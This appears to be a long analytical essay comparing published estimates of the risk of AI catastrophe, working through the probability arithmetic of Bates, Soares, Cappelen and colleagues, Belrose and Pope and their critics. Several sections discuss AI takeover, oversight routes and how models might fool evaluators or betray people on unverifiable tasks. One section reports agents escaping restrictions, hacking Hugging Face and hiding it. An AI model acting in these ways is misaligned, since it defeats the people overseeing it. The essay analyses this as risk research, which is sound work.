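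Extreme draws are not necessary for this. Suppose each of the six steps is equally likely to be 30 percent or 90 percent, so that its average is still 60. If the draws are independent, there are 64 equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 30 percent | Combinations out of 64 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.1% |
| 1 | 6 | 17.7% |
| 2 | 15 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.2% |
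| 6 | 1 | 0.07% |

The number of low steps is distributed symmetrically around three, but each extra low step divides the risk by three, so the risks bunch together near zero and spread out at the high end. About 66 percent of the combinations have a risk below 3 percent, and the median risk is 2.0 percent.

The arithmetic mean of the 64 results is still 4.7 percent, as it was when every step was exactly 60 percent, because the average of a product of independent draws is the product of their averages. Uncertainty about the steps lowers the typical risk, but a few high-risk combinations keep the average the same. The geometric mean of the odds falls to 2.0 percent because it gives those combinations less weight.

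Bates checked that the spread in the answers was causing the skew. When he varied each of Carlsmith's original numbers by no more than 1 percent, the simulation gave almost the same result as simple multiplication.

### Which average is the risk?

If two worlds are equally likely, one with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and the other with a 90 percent risk, the arithmetic mean of the risks is 45.5 percent. The odds of catastrophe in the two worlds are 1:99 and 9:1, and their product is 1/11. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of that, about 0.30, which corresponds to a risk of about 23 percent.

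Several of Bates's readers objected that someone who doesn't know which world they live in should put the risk at 45.5 percent. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is the sum of the risk in each world multiplied by the chance of being in that world. If a thousand civilisations faced this situation, about 500 would be in each kind of world, and about 5 + 450 = 455 would suffer a catastrophe. A forecaster who said 23 percent would expect only about half as many.

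One reader turned this into a bet. You win $80 if two coins both land heads, and lose $20 otherwise. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2 percent or 98 percent of the time, which you consider equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1 or 49 percent. The arithmetic mean is 25 percent, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 percent, which would make the bet appear to lose $11 on average. Anyone who played many times, with the second coin chosen afresh each time, would make money.

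The geometric mean also depends on how finely someone describes their uncertainty. A person who puts the risk at 45.5 percent might notice that this figure combines the two worlds above. Taking the geometric mean would then lower their estimate to 23 percent, even though they have learned nothing new about AI. The person who maximises average log-odds makes a similar mistake when they refuse a free test because its results seem to lower humanity's chances.

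The Fermi paradox does not provide a precedent for the 1.6 percent either. Bates repeats an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none, because the chance of that was 50 percent. The average misleads because it is a number of civilisations, while the question is about a probability. Each run of the AI simulation, by contrast, already produces a probability of catastrophe. Sandberg and colleagues also take an arithmetic mean over all the values their uncertain quantities might have when they work out the chance of an empty galaxy.

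One reader pointed out that the simulation's results also rule out 1.6 percent as the overall risk. In 7.6 percent of the runs, the risk was above 35 percent. Even if the risk were zero in every other run, the overall risk would be at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percent.

Bates replied that both averages were defensible summaries and that he only weakly preferred the geometric one. He thought the choice between them mattered less than the distribution, because people should act differently in low-risk and high-risk worlds. He compared this to buying a house in a neighbourhood where some of the wiring is faulty. If one particular electrician did the wiring, the house has a 50 percent chance of catching fire each year; otherwise the chance is 1 percent. A buyer who knows only that the average is about 10 percent might buy expensive insurance. The buyer would do better to find out who did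 the wiring, then either sell the house or stop worrying.

This is a good argument for investigating, but not for using the geometric mean. For the average to be 10 percent, Smith must have wired about 18 percent of the houses. The geometric mean of the odds then gives a probability of about 2.3 percent. An insurer who set premiums by that figure would soon go bankrupt, since 10 percent of the houses burn each year. Until the buyer finds out whether Smith wired the house, 10 percent is the right figure for deciding what insurance is worth.

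### Pooling several forecasters

Geometric means are better suited to combining several forecasters' opinions about the same event. Suppose one forecaster says 1 percent, another says 90 percent, and both then see evidence that doubles the odds. Their estimates become 2.0 and 94.7 percent. The geometric mean of their odds also doubles, as it should if the group is to update on evidence the way its members do. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises only from 45.5 to 48.4 percent, which multiplies the odds by 1.12. Supporters of the geometric method also cite two large comparisons in which it predicted events more accurately than the arithmetic mean or the median.

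They make an exception for estimates based on models that cannot both be true. If the two forecasters have noticed different evidence, the truth may well lie between their estimates. But if one is right about how AI works and the other is wrong, the situation is more like the two worlds, and the arithmetic mean is appropriate.

The survey answers are opinions, so pooling them geometrically is reasonable. But Bates presents each simulated product as a possible world, and it matters a great deal whether one pools before or after multiplying. The same survey of 42 people supports all of these estimates:

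| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average the direct estimates of the overall risk | 23.2% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
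| Mix answers from different people, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

The geometric mean of the odds gives extra weight to answers near 0 or 100 percent. Many answers about single steps were close to certain, and an answer of 99.9 percent has odds of 999:1, so geometric pooling raises the estimate for those steps. Most of the products are small, so pooling after multiplying lowers the total. Much of the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent therefore comes from applying the same average at a different stage of the calculation.

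### When the uncertainties are linked

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid even if the steps influence each other, because each probability already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The simulation also assumes that the errors in these probabilities are unrelated. For example, it assumes that finding alignment to be harder than people thought would not change the odds that containing an AI is also harder than they thought.

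In the example of six steps that are each 30 or 90 percent, the average risk depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, so that all six were low or all six were high, half of the worlds would have a 0.07 percent risk and half would have a 53.1 percent risk. The arithmetic mean would be 26.6 percent, nearly six times the 4.7 percent for independent steps.

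One reader imagined a survey of only two people. An optimist gives every step 10 percent, for a total risk of one in a million, and a pessimist gives every step 99 percent, for a total of 94 percent. The arithmetic mean of their totals is 47 percent. If a simulation mixes their answers at random, the mean falls to 2.6 percent, because 62 of the 64 possible combinations include answers from both people and so describe worlds that neither believes in.

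Bates calls his method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, people might first reach AGI by copying a human brain into software, which could also make alignment easy. He later tested the survey answers for correlations and found more than chance would produce, though mostly around the alignment step. Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean in the table, from 9.65 to 17.3 percent, although a few missing answers make this only a rough measure of the effect. Bates granted that treating the parameters as independent might be cutting his result by about half, but he didn't think this was fatal when the uncertainty covered a factor of ten or more.

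Some of the correlation could come from a bias among respondents, such as general optimism, which mixing their answers would help to remove. But some could reflect real connections between the steps, which mixing would wrongly erase. Carlsmith had warned of a related error in any long chain, where people may treat the steps as less connected than they are because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. Other critics reject the chain and argue that many separate failures could each lead to catastrophe.

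The 1.6 percent estimate also depends on a few very low answers. Only 10 of the 42 respondents gave any step a probability below 10 percent, and one of them did so for four steps. At a reader's suggestion, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent.

### Low-risk and high-risk worlds

Without the 1.6 percent figure, the survey still gives an average risk of roughly 10 to 17 percent, but that average may combine very different situations, which matters for the logistic model. Suppose a 50 percent chance of success is the average of two equally likely worlds, one with a 1 percent chance and the other with a 99 percent chance. Doubling the odds in both worlds raises the average chance by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 16.7 if both had a 50 percent chance, because neither world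 is near the middle of the logistic curve.

Bates therefore wants funders to spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low. If it is high, it could be worth giving up many of AI's economic benefits for safety. If it is low, people could treat AI more like natural pandemics, with modest precautions and a massive response if something went wrong. He does not think a low risk would justify ignoring the problem. He says he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation had a 1.6 percent chance of killing him.

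The survey measures disagreement between people, so it is weak evidence about how many worlds of each kind there are. Two respondents could both answer "50 percent" even if one is sure that alignment has exactly a 50 percent chance of being hard and the other thinks it is either almost certainly easy or almost certainly hard. Sandberg and colleagues also began with the variation in published estimates, but they then assessed the scientific uncertainty in each quantity directly, which nobody has done for Bates's six steps.

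A wide spread of risks doesn't show that effort is useless, either. As one reader argued, alignment might be easy if only well-funded companies can build AGI, and nearly impossible if anyone can. People could then reduce the risk by influencing who can build it, even if their efforts would make little difference in either case.

Which step best separates high-risk worlds from low-risk ones is less clear than the essay's summary suggests. In the summary, Bates picks out the probability that alignment turns out to be easy. In his results, the probability that alignment is hard is 20 percent or less in many worlds with a risk below 3 percent, but in almost none with a risk above 35 percent. This is largely arithmetic, because the risk is a product of probabilities and can't be larger than the smallest of them. Bates's detailed results and his later summary instead point to containment, meaning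 whether people could stop an AI that was trying to disempower them. The experts also disagreed most with the other respondents about containment. They put the chance of failing to contain such an AI at 75.9 percent, compared with 57.0 percent for the whole group.

Changing one step at a time in the 18.7 percent estimate shows roughly how much each answer matters. A 60 percent chance of containing the AI would lower the risk only to 13 percent, although Bates says a safe world would then be very likely. A 20 percent probability that alignment is hard would lower the risk to about 5 percent. Proof that alignment is hard would raise the risk only to about 26 percent, because the other five steps would still have to happen.

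## The case for a risk above 90 percent

Carlsmith and Bates multiplied the chances of steps that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, so each extra step lowered the estimated risk. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted on 27 July 2022, Nate Soares, now the president of MIRI, instead lists things that must all go right for humanity to survive, so each extra item raises the estimated risk. "Disjunctive" means that any one of many failures would be enough for ruin.

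Soares puts the chance that misaligned AI causes ruin "in our lifetimes" above 90 percent. He leaves out misuse, which he expects to be a much smaller danger in a world that has managed everything on his list.

### What has to go right

The list has 16 conditions in three groups. Soares gives no probabilities for them individually.

| Group | What has to go right |
|---|---|
| The world | Some way of using early AGI would prevent disaster; a leading developer knows it and accepts it; that developer has time to build, align and use the system; no government gets in the way |
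| Technical work | Alignment researchers shape how developers build AGI; they foresee every lethal problem in time to solve it; they work on the problems productively; many people can share the work, or there is plenty of time; they do much of it before any AGI exists to study, or the world holds off using misaligned AGI |
| The developer | The team cares about alignment in the right ways; managers can tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure; staff notice warning signs; those staff have enough influence; the team does not split up; it does not leak the technology; it does not leak its earlier insights |

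Soares calls this a toy model and adds two qualifications. A good enough technical solution could make up for a badly run team or for poor cooperation in the wider world. Humanity might also avoid the problem, for example by copying human brains into software before anyone builds AGI. That possibility sets a minimum chance of survival, though he thinks it is low.

His main reason for expecting failure is that institutions handle new dangers badly. He points out that early in the COVID pandemic the US federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. (One reader defended the officials on the grounds that supplies were short.) He also thinks most alignment research doesn't try to address the problems he considers lethal. Technical researchers and policymakers can each see that their own field is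 in trouble but assume that the other group will cope.

The list covers the ways people could fail to align AGI. Another reader objected that it omits the premise that a misaligned AGI would defeat humanity. If such an AGI had only a 50 percent chance of winning, the risk could not exceed 50 percent even if alignment were certain to fail.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) supplies part of the missing argument. Engineers can train AI directly for mathematics and engineering, which evolution never selected for in humans, and software improves with more computing power. Training a system also takes far more computing power than running it, so developers could run many copies once it is trained. MIRI considers this argument disjunctive too, because any one of several advantages, such as speed, would be enough for AI to overtake human scientists quickly.

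The full case still depends partly on several conditions all holding. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concerns AI that can match human scientists and engineers. It makes three claims about what should happen by default, without a breakthrough: such systems will not value human survival for its own sake, systems that lack this value and understand their situation will want to kill all humans if they can, and developers will make early systems powerful enough to do it. It concludes that ruin is then very likely if a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is very unlikely to come first. For the three defaults and the absence of a timely breakthrough to give a risk of 90 percent, each of these four conditions would need a probability of about 97.4 percent, assuming that they are equally likely and that each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions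 holding.

### How fragile the multiplication is

When survival depends on many conditions, small changes in the probability of each one greatly change the result. If survival requires ten independent conditions, each with a 70 percent chance of being met, the chance of survival is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, it is 35 percent. For Soares's 16 conditions, the same two probabilities give 0.3 and 19 percent. Few people could say whether managers have a 70 or a 90 percent chance of recognising a fake alignment solution.

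The conditions are also unlikely to be independent. A society that can do one of these difficult things can probably do others. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that humanity turns out to be competent, which makes every condition more likely:

| Average chance of each condition | Chance if humanity is competent / incompetent | Survival, ten independent conditions | Survival, with shared competence | Survival, perfect correlation |
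|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% / 45% | 2.8% | 30% | 70% |
| 90% | 99% / 81% | 35% | 51% | 90% |

Soares anticipated this objection. He agrees that the conditions are correlated, and that adding more of them cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, but he thinks that chance is small. He thinks a shock such as a minor AI disaster would leave the world in some new and stranger state, and would not persuade everyone to adopt sensible policies.

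The length of the list matters much less than it seems to. If a competent humanity would meet each of ten conditions with 99 percent probability, and an incompetent one would certainly fail, the risk is above 90 percent only if the chance of competence is below about 11 percent. With a 30 percent chance of competence, the risk is about 73 percent.

Soares's structure also explains why a pessimist might see little value in any single project. With ten independent conditions at 70 percent, making one of them certain raises the chance of survival from 2.8 to 4.0 percent, a gain of half a bit. Raising all ten to 90 percent gains 4.2 bits. But if the other nine conditions were already certain, making the last one certain would add 30 percentage points.

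A commenter on the post doubted that such a list could ever justify extreme confidence. The commenter was very sure that nobody would build a perpetual motion machine in the next century, but that confidence came from the laws of physics, not from a list of ways such machines might break. Likewise, people can be confident that their next flight won't crash because millions of flights have landed safely. The commenter saw no similar basis for near-certainty about AGI, and argued that something outside the model could always rescue humanity.

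Someone replied with probabilities for three such rescues: under 5 percent that progress in deep learning stalls for decades, under 10 percent that strong regulation comes in time, and under 10 percent that alignment is easy. If these are independent, and ruin is certain if none of them happens, the risk is at least 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 77 percent. That supports a high estimate, but a risk of 90 percent would require the three probabilities to be less than half those upper limits.

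### The discount on hopeful plans

In his "Death With Dignity" post, Yudkowsky gives a further reason for pessimism. He claims that if a plan in a complicated and untested field seems to have a 40 percent chance of working, its real chance is 0 percent. If even he thought a plan should definitely work, he would give it perhaps a 50 percent chance, to allow for unexpected disasters.

Hidden problems that ruin half of all plans, however good the plans look, cannot explain both figures. If they did ruin half, a plan that seemed certain to work would have a 50 percent chance, but one that seemed 40 percent likely to work would have a 20 percent chance, which is far from zero.

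A fixed penalty in log-odds comes closer. If "definitely" means 99 percent, lowering it to 50 percent divides the odds by 99, a loss of 6.6 bits. The same penalty lowers 40 percent to 0.7 percent. The difference matters to anyone with several plans. Ten independent plans with a 20 percent chance each would give an 89 percent chance that at least one works, compared with 6.5 percent if each had a 0.7 percent chance.

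Whether a penalty this large is reasonable depends on how often plans in the field succeed and how well people can judge them. Suppose a good researcher is five times as likely to estimate a 40 percent chance of success for a plan that will work as for one that will fail. If one plan in 1,000 works, a plan with that estimate has only a 0.5 percent chance of success, roughly as Yudkowsky claims. If one in ten works, it has a 36 percent chance, and the researcher hardly needs to adjust the estimate. The rule is therefore right if success is very rare in this field, which optimists dispute. Yudkowsky compares alignment to rocket prototypes and computer security, but doesn't count how many plans seemed 40 percent likely to work and then failed.

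The discount also applies only to first impressions. A researcher whose estimate of 40 percent already allows for hidden problems would count those problems twice by applying it.

An AI company's plan to build superintelligence and a misaligned system's plan to take over the world are both complicated plans in untested fields. If Yudkowsky's general rule about hopeful plans implied that these would fail too, the risk would be low. He could reasonably answer that companies can fail many times and try again, while the first serious alignment failure may be the last, and that a superintelligence would plan far better than people do. But those answers rest on claims about the number of attempts and the system's abilities, which the rule does not establish.

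### When uncertainty is bad news

In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023), the safety researcher Lauro Langosco disputes a common objection to estimates above 90 percent, that nobody can predict the future so well. He defines p(doom) as the chance of an AGI takeover, human extinction from AGI, or both.

Langosco distinguishes "default-success" situations from "default-failure" ones. Modern aviation is default-success because engineers have decades of experience and a crash usually takes several failures at once, such as bad weather, a misunderstanding and a skipped checklist. A new computer program is default-failure. It usually crashes the first time its author runs it, and fixing one bug only reveals the next. Rocket test launches are default-failure because people are trying something new, and computer security is because a competent adversary is looking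 for a way in. He thinks building AGI is default-failure for both reasons.

When failure is the default, ignorance makes failure more likely. Suppose a company's head of security believes its system is almost certainly insecure but doesn't fully understand it. That lack of understanding shouldn't reassure a colleague, because engineers are less likely to have protected a system they misunderstand.

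The overall risk can depend heavily on the default, meaning how things usually go if a forecaster's model is wrong. For example, a forecaster might have a model that puts the risk at 99 percent but be only 70 percent confident in it. The overall risk is then 71 percent if the default risk is 5 percent, and 98 percent if the default risk is 95 percent.

The earlier averaging over uncertain difficulty treated errors in both directions as equally likely. Langosco gives a reason a pessimist might reject that symmetry, though he does not completely reject it himself. He describes how someone could start from a risk of 99 percent, notice that most surprises would be bad, and then add up the possible good ones. Regulation might delay AGI by about ten years, research on how models work might progress faster than expected, or scientists might become more careful. If such surprises together have about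 a 10 percent chance of saving humanity, the final risk estimate is about 90 percent. Averaging over difficulty can lower a 99 percent risk by a similar amount, so the two methods need not differ much. Langosco says his own estimate is not above 90 percent.

He also argues that 90 percent is less extreme than it sounds. Someone hearing about the danger for the first time might reasonably put the risk at 0.1 percent. Going from there to 30 percent takes 8.7 doublings of the odds, and going from 30 to 90 percent takes only 4.4 more. People who accept 30 percent have therefore already let arguments about AI move them most of the way to 90 percent.

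Readers of *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* objected that the whole dispute is about which outcome to treat as the default. A failed rocket or program usually just doesn't work, and an AGI project that failed in the same way would produce a useless system without causing a catastrophe. Failure leads to ruin by default only if the project builds something very powerful but fails to give it acceptable goals. One reader compared AGI to a bomb made from a chemical that nobody has yet produced. In this comparison, uncertainty about whether the chemical can exist should lower the risk estimate, but uncertainty about whether people could defuse the finished bomb should not. Langosco agreed that his argument would not convince a sceptic that the risk is high, and that it needs a separate argument for why alignment fails by default.

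### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) take the opposite approach. They look for ways humanity could survive, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. They consider the next few thousand years and define destruction as extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. This definition excludes a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people free in their personal lives.

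Their four routes are:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- Alignment: AI becomes that powerful, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful systems do want to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

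Cappelen and colleagues see serious problems with relying on a technical plateau or a ban. A plateau would have to last through thousands of years of research. Even ruling out superintelligence may not be enough, because millions of AI systems with human-level ability could also be dangerous. A ban requires decision-makers to accept that AI is extremely dangerous, to value safety above its benefits, and to stop a race that no country or company can stop alone.

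Alignment does not require a morally perfect AI, only one with no interest in destroying humanity. But even an indifferent AI could compete with people for resources or resist their control. If it left Earth, developers would go back to trying to build one that stayed and was useful.

Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist. A 0.1 percent annual risk of a fatal lapse adds up to about 5 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over 1,000. This analysis differs from Soares's partly because he considers only a lifetime.

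Because each route is a fallback for the ones before it, the risk is the product of the four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. Cappelen and colleagues work out the risk for several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
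| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper gives a risk range of 24 to 81 percent for someone who thinks each route has a 5 to 25 percent chance of success, but the lower figure should be 32. It also gives the strong optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that factor applies to their risks. Their chances of survival are 99.99 and 34.4 percent, which differ by a factor of about three.

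"AI Survival Stories" does not defend any row of its table as correct, but it argues that the difficulties with each route to survival rule out the strong optimist's position and make a risk below 5 percent hard to defend. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance needs more than a 75 percent chance of survival through alignment or oversight, if neither plateau happens, to keep the risk below 5 percent.

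An estimate above 90 percent is difficult to reach in this framework, because if all four routes are equally likely to work, each must have less than a 2.6 percent chance. Raising the pessimist's chance for oversight alone from 10 to 90 percent lowers the risk from 66 to 7 percent, so someone who accepts the four routes could sensibly put most of the effort into one. Soares has reason to want improvement everywhere at once, because securing one condition out of ten barely helps in his framework.

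### How different the two structures are

The estimated risk depends heavily on whether survival requires every condition to be met or only one. If the conditions are like four independent coin tosses, the risk is 94 percent when all four must land heads and 6 percent when one head is enough.

Correlation brings the two results closer together, because it raises the chance of survival when everything must go right and lowers it when any one success is enough. Suppose it is equally likely that all four coins land heads 80 percent of the time or that all four land heads 20 percent of the time. The risk is then 79 percent if every coin must land heads and 21 percent if one is enough. If the four coins always land the same way, both risks are 50 percent. Some correlation between the four routes seems likely. Cappelen and colleagues note that an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder to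 oversee, and a government too disorganised to agree on a ban might also regulate badly.

A single route to success can itself have several requirements that must all be met, as a ban has three. Soares's 16 conditions mostly describe one route, in which a careful developer aligns AGI and uses it to protect the world. His list does not include a lasting global ban, so someone who thinks a ban is fairly likely could accept all 16 conditions and still reject his conclusion.

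The post *P(doom|AGI) is high* puts the risk at about 90 percent if anyone builds AGI. It argues that humanity must solve four separate problems: specifying the right goals, getting a system to adopt them, preventing misuse, and managing a world with many AI developers. In a long exchange in the comments, a critic replied that the argument is disjunctive only if each problem is likely to cause doom even if people solve all the others. The critic thought the post had not shown this for any of them. The author answered that nobody even claimed to have a workable solution to any of the four.

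To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the four problems has a 50 percent chance of remaining unsolved, independently of the others. If any unsolved problem is certain to be fatal, the risk is 94 percent. If each unsolved problem has a 20 percent chance of being fatal, the risk is 34 percent. Pessimists usually defend the claim that the problems are unsolved, but the estimate depends just as much on how likely an unsolved problem is to kill everyone.

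### Estimates since 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*). The book compares AI development to alchemy because companies are building software they do not understand, Albergotti (2025) reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. Yudkowsky told a New York Times reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5 percent chance of AI killing him, according to the profile *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025).

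Critics question whether the book supports such a strong claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize its evidence, and Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the book's case depends on unresolved questions.

The book's claim applies only if someone builds superintelligence, so it allows more hope than the title suggests. In October 2026 Soares said on a podcast that humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left, but that he did not consider the outcome inevitable. For example, if there is a 55 percent chance that a developer builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 99 percent risk if that happens, the ten-year risk is about 54 percent. Soares's remark does not show that he has lowered his 2022 estimate, which covered a lifetime.

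Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, also reports Soares's comparison with a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Soares would be sure of losing without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate. The comparison is a good example of confidence in an outcome without confidence in the details. But people expect Carlsen to win because they have seen the results of his games, and there are no such results for superintelligence.

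Steven Byrnes gave a similar figure in a podcast episode, putting p(doom) at 90 percent on the current path to superintelligence. Shapira (2026) refers to the episode in *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*.

### What evidence could decide between them

Accidents provide some evidence about whether safeguards fail together. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents had begun escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May. The company partly disclosed the problem at the end of July, and an investigation in August found it was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

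The agents' training, the barriers around them and the company's public reporting all fell short in the same few months. Correlated failures like these make four safeguards less protective than they look. But this is only one case, and the agents were not powerful enough to destroy humanity, so it is weak evidence about whether a final safeguard would hold against a system that was.

Governments' responses to such accidents test Soares's premise about competence more directly. In 2022 he thought that expecting a warning to wake people up was wishful thinking. In 2026 he said the Hugging Face incident gave him hope, because it had publicly demonstrated parts of his argument and, as far as anyone knows, had done no lasting harm. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have prevented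 it by adjusting the system. An enforced international limit after a moderate accident would be strong evidence that Soares had underestimated humanity. If several serious accidents led only to small technical fixes, a ban would look much less likely.

The alignment part of the case depends heavily on whether good behaviour in today's models predicts good behaviour in far more capable ones. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, identifies this as an important disagreement between the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one of the book's critics. Researchers can partly test it by using results from weaker models to predict how each new model will behave, then checking the prediction. If these predictions kept proving right, alignment would look more like aviation, where experience carries over from one aircraft to the next. A pessimist could still object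 that every model tested so far was too weak to take over, and that a system able to do so might behave differently.

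## The case for a risk near 1 percent, and for an open outcome

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope expect people to keep control of AI systems even when they become far more capable than today. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, first gives the figure as the risk of human extinction, then discusses it as the chance that a takeover ever happens. Neither Belrose nor Pope seems to have published a different number since.

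### Why AI might be easy to control

Belrose and Pope note that developers can read and change every number in a neural network, whereas an employer cannot read an employee's neurons. Training relies on this access. An algorithm calculates how a small change to each number would affect the system's score, then adjusts all the numbers to raise the score. Belrose and Pope liken the developers to the brain's innate reward system, which seems fairly simple but leaves most people with some concern for others.

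Developers also control what a system experiences during testing. They can put it in thousands of simulated situations and erase its memory after each one, which no psychologist can do with a human subject.

The training data also helps, because language models learn from text full of human moral judgments. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope had already argued that people develop many general goals, and that the data contains far more examples of people pursuing complex goals than of people pursuing one goal single-mindedly. A human-like mixture of goals should therefore be easier for a system trained on this data to learn than a single strange goal.

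Pope has also argued that training works against hidden goals. A system with a hidden goal has to reason from that goal to the behaviour its trainers reward, which makes its computation longer. He thinks networks tend to learn shorter computations, because more settings of their parameters can produce them.

Belrose and Pope argue that developers can control systems more capable than people because each generation of controllable AI helps them control the next. They see no obvious point at which this process must stop.

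### Replies to Belrose and Pope

The safety researcher Sam Marks agreed with much of this, including that direct access is an advantage and that AI is easy to teach to imitate human value judgments. His main worry was that human evaluators reward work that looks good to them. If a subtle trick earns a higher score than honest work, precise control over training will reinforce the trick. A model can learn such tricks only once it is capable enough to fool its evaluators, so good behaviour in weaker models would give no warning of the problem.

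Being able to read the numbers in a neural network also doesn't mean that researchers understand them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* accepts that researchers could probably work out what happens inside these networks eventually, but doubts that they will do so in time.

Byrnes thinks most of the essay applies only to systems like the language models of 2023, which stay the same after training. He expects later systems to keep learning as people do, so that even reading the morning newspaper would change them and cast doubt on earlier test results. Belrose denies that the argument depends on language models and says developers could include this kind of learning in their tests. They could do this for reading a newspaper, but it would be harder for Byrnes's more realistic case, in which a system spends years teaching itself new fields in a job that nobody foresaw when testing it.

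A risk of 1 percent is plausible only if the chain of generations is very reliable. If control fails at 1 percent of handovers, ten handovers carry a risk of nearly 10 percent. Keeping the total at 1 percent requires a failure rate of about 0.1 percent per handover. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, pointed out that the chain works only if each generation is truly aligned. Developers might get useful work out of untrustworthy systems by monitoring them closely, but those systems could still betray people on tasks too hard for anyone to check. Marks and Greenblatt both thought an estimate below 1 percent needed a concrete account of how the handovers would work.

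Byrnes would remain pessimistic even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because people might not use it. Someone could build an AI with a powerful drive to win a war or make money, or could build one just to see what happens. Suppose a perfect solution exists, but there is a 20 percent chance that someone releases a powerful system without it, and a 10 percent chance that such a release leads to takeover. The risk is then 2 percent, twice Belrose and Pope's figure.

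More recent models have given optimists more evidence to cite. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* (2026) finds them impressive and reports basically trusting them, but mostly because they could not seize power if they tried. It also says that their pleasant behaviour does not resolve the worry that rewarding systems for the results of long tasks could teach them to pursue goals ruthlessly. This kind of training weakens the argument from human data, because the system learns from what succeeds as well as from what people have written.

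### Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reached a similar figure by a different method in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He estimated a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He adds about 8 percent for the chance that people use AI to cause such a disaster, which brings his total for AI above 10 percent.

He lists five things that could save humanity and gives each a probability on the assumption that the others fail. The risk is the product of the five chances of failure:

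0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

| What could save humanity | Chance that it does | Risk if this chance were zero |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 8.6% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.6% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the technology down | 60% | 6.5% |
| Superintelligence cannot overpower humanity | 20% | 3.2% |

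The two alignment factors tie for the largest effect on the estimated risk. Setting either to zero more than triples the risk, and setting both to zero raises it to 29 percent. By comparison, Bentham's Bulldog later raised the chance that a superintelligence could overpower humanity from 70 to 80 percent, which increased the total risk only from 2.3 to 2.6 percent.

His confidence in ordinary training comes largely from existing models. Developers reward behaviour they like, the models mostly behave well, and the reasoning the models write out before answering shows no serious plans for takeover. If ordinary training is not enough, he hopes that lie detectors, tools that read a model's internal states, tests that give models staged opportunities to misbehave, and AI systems that do alignment research will help.

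Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He thinks no existing model is aligned, and that they look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. He also argues that training a model on human ratings, usually called RLHF, teaches it to tell people what they want to hear, so a model trained this way by slaveholders would have defended slavery. A reader answered that Bentham's Bulldog was using "RLHF" as shorthand for all ordinary alignment methods, and Harms accepted that this might undercut part of his reply.

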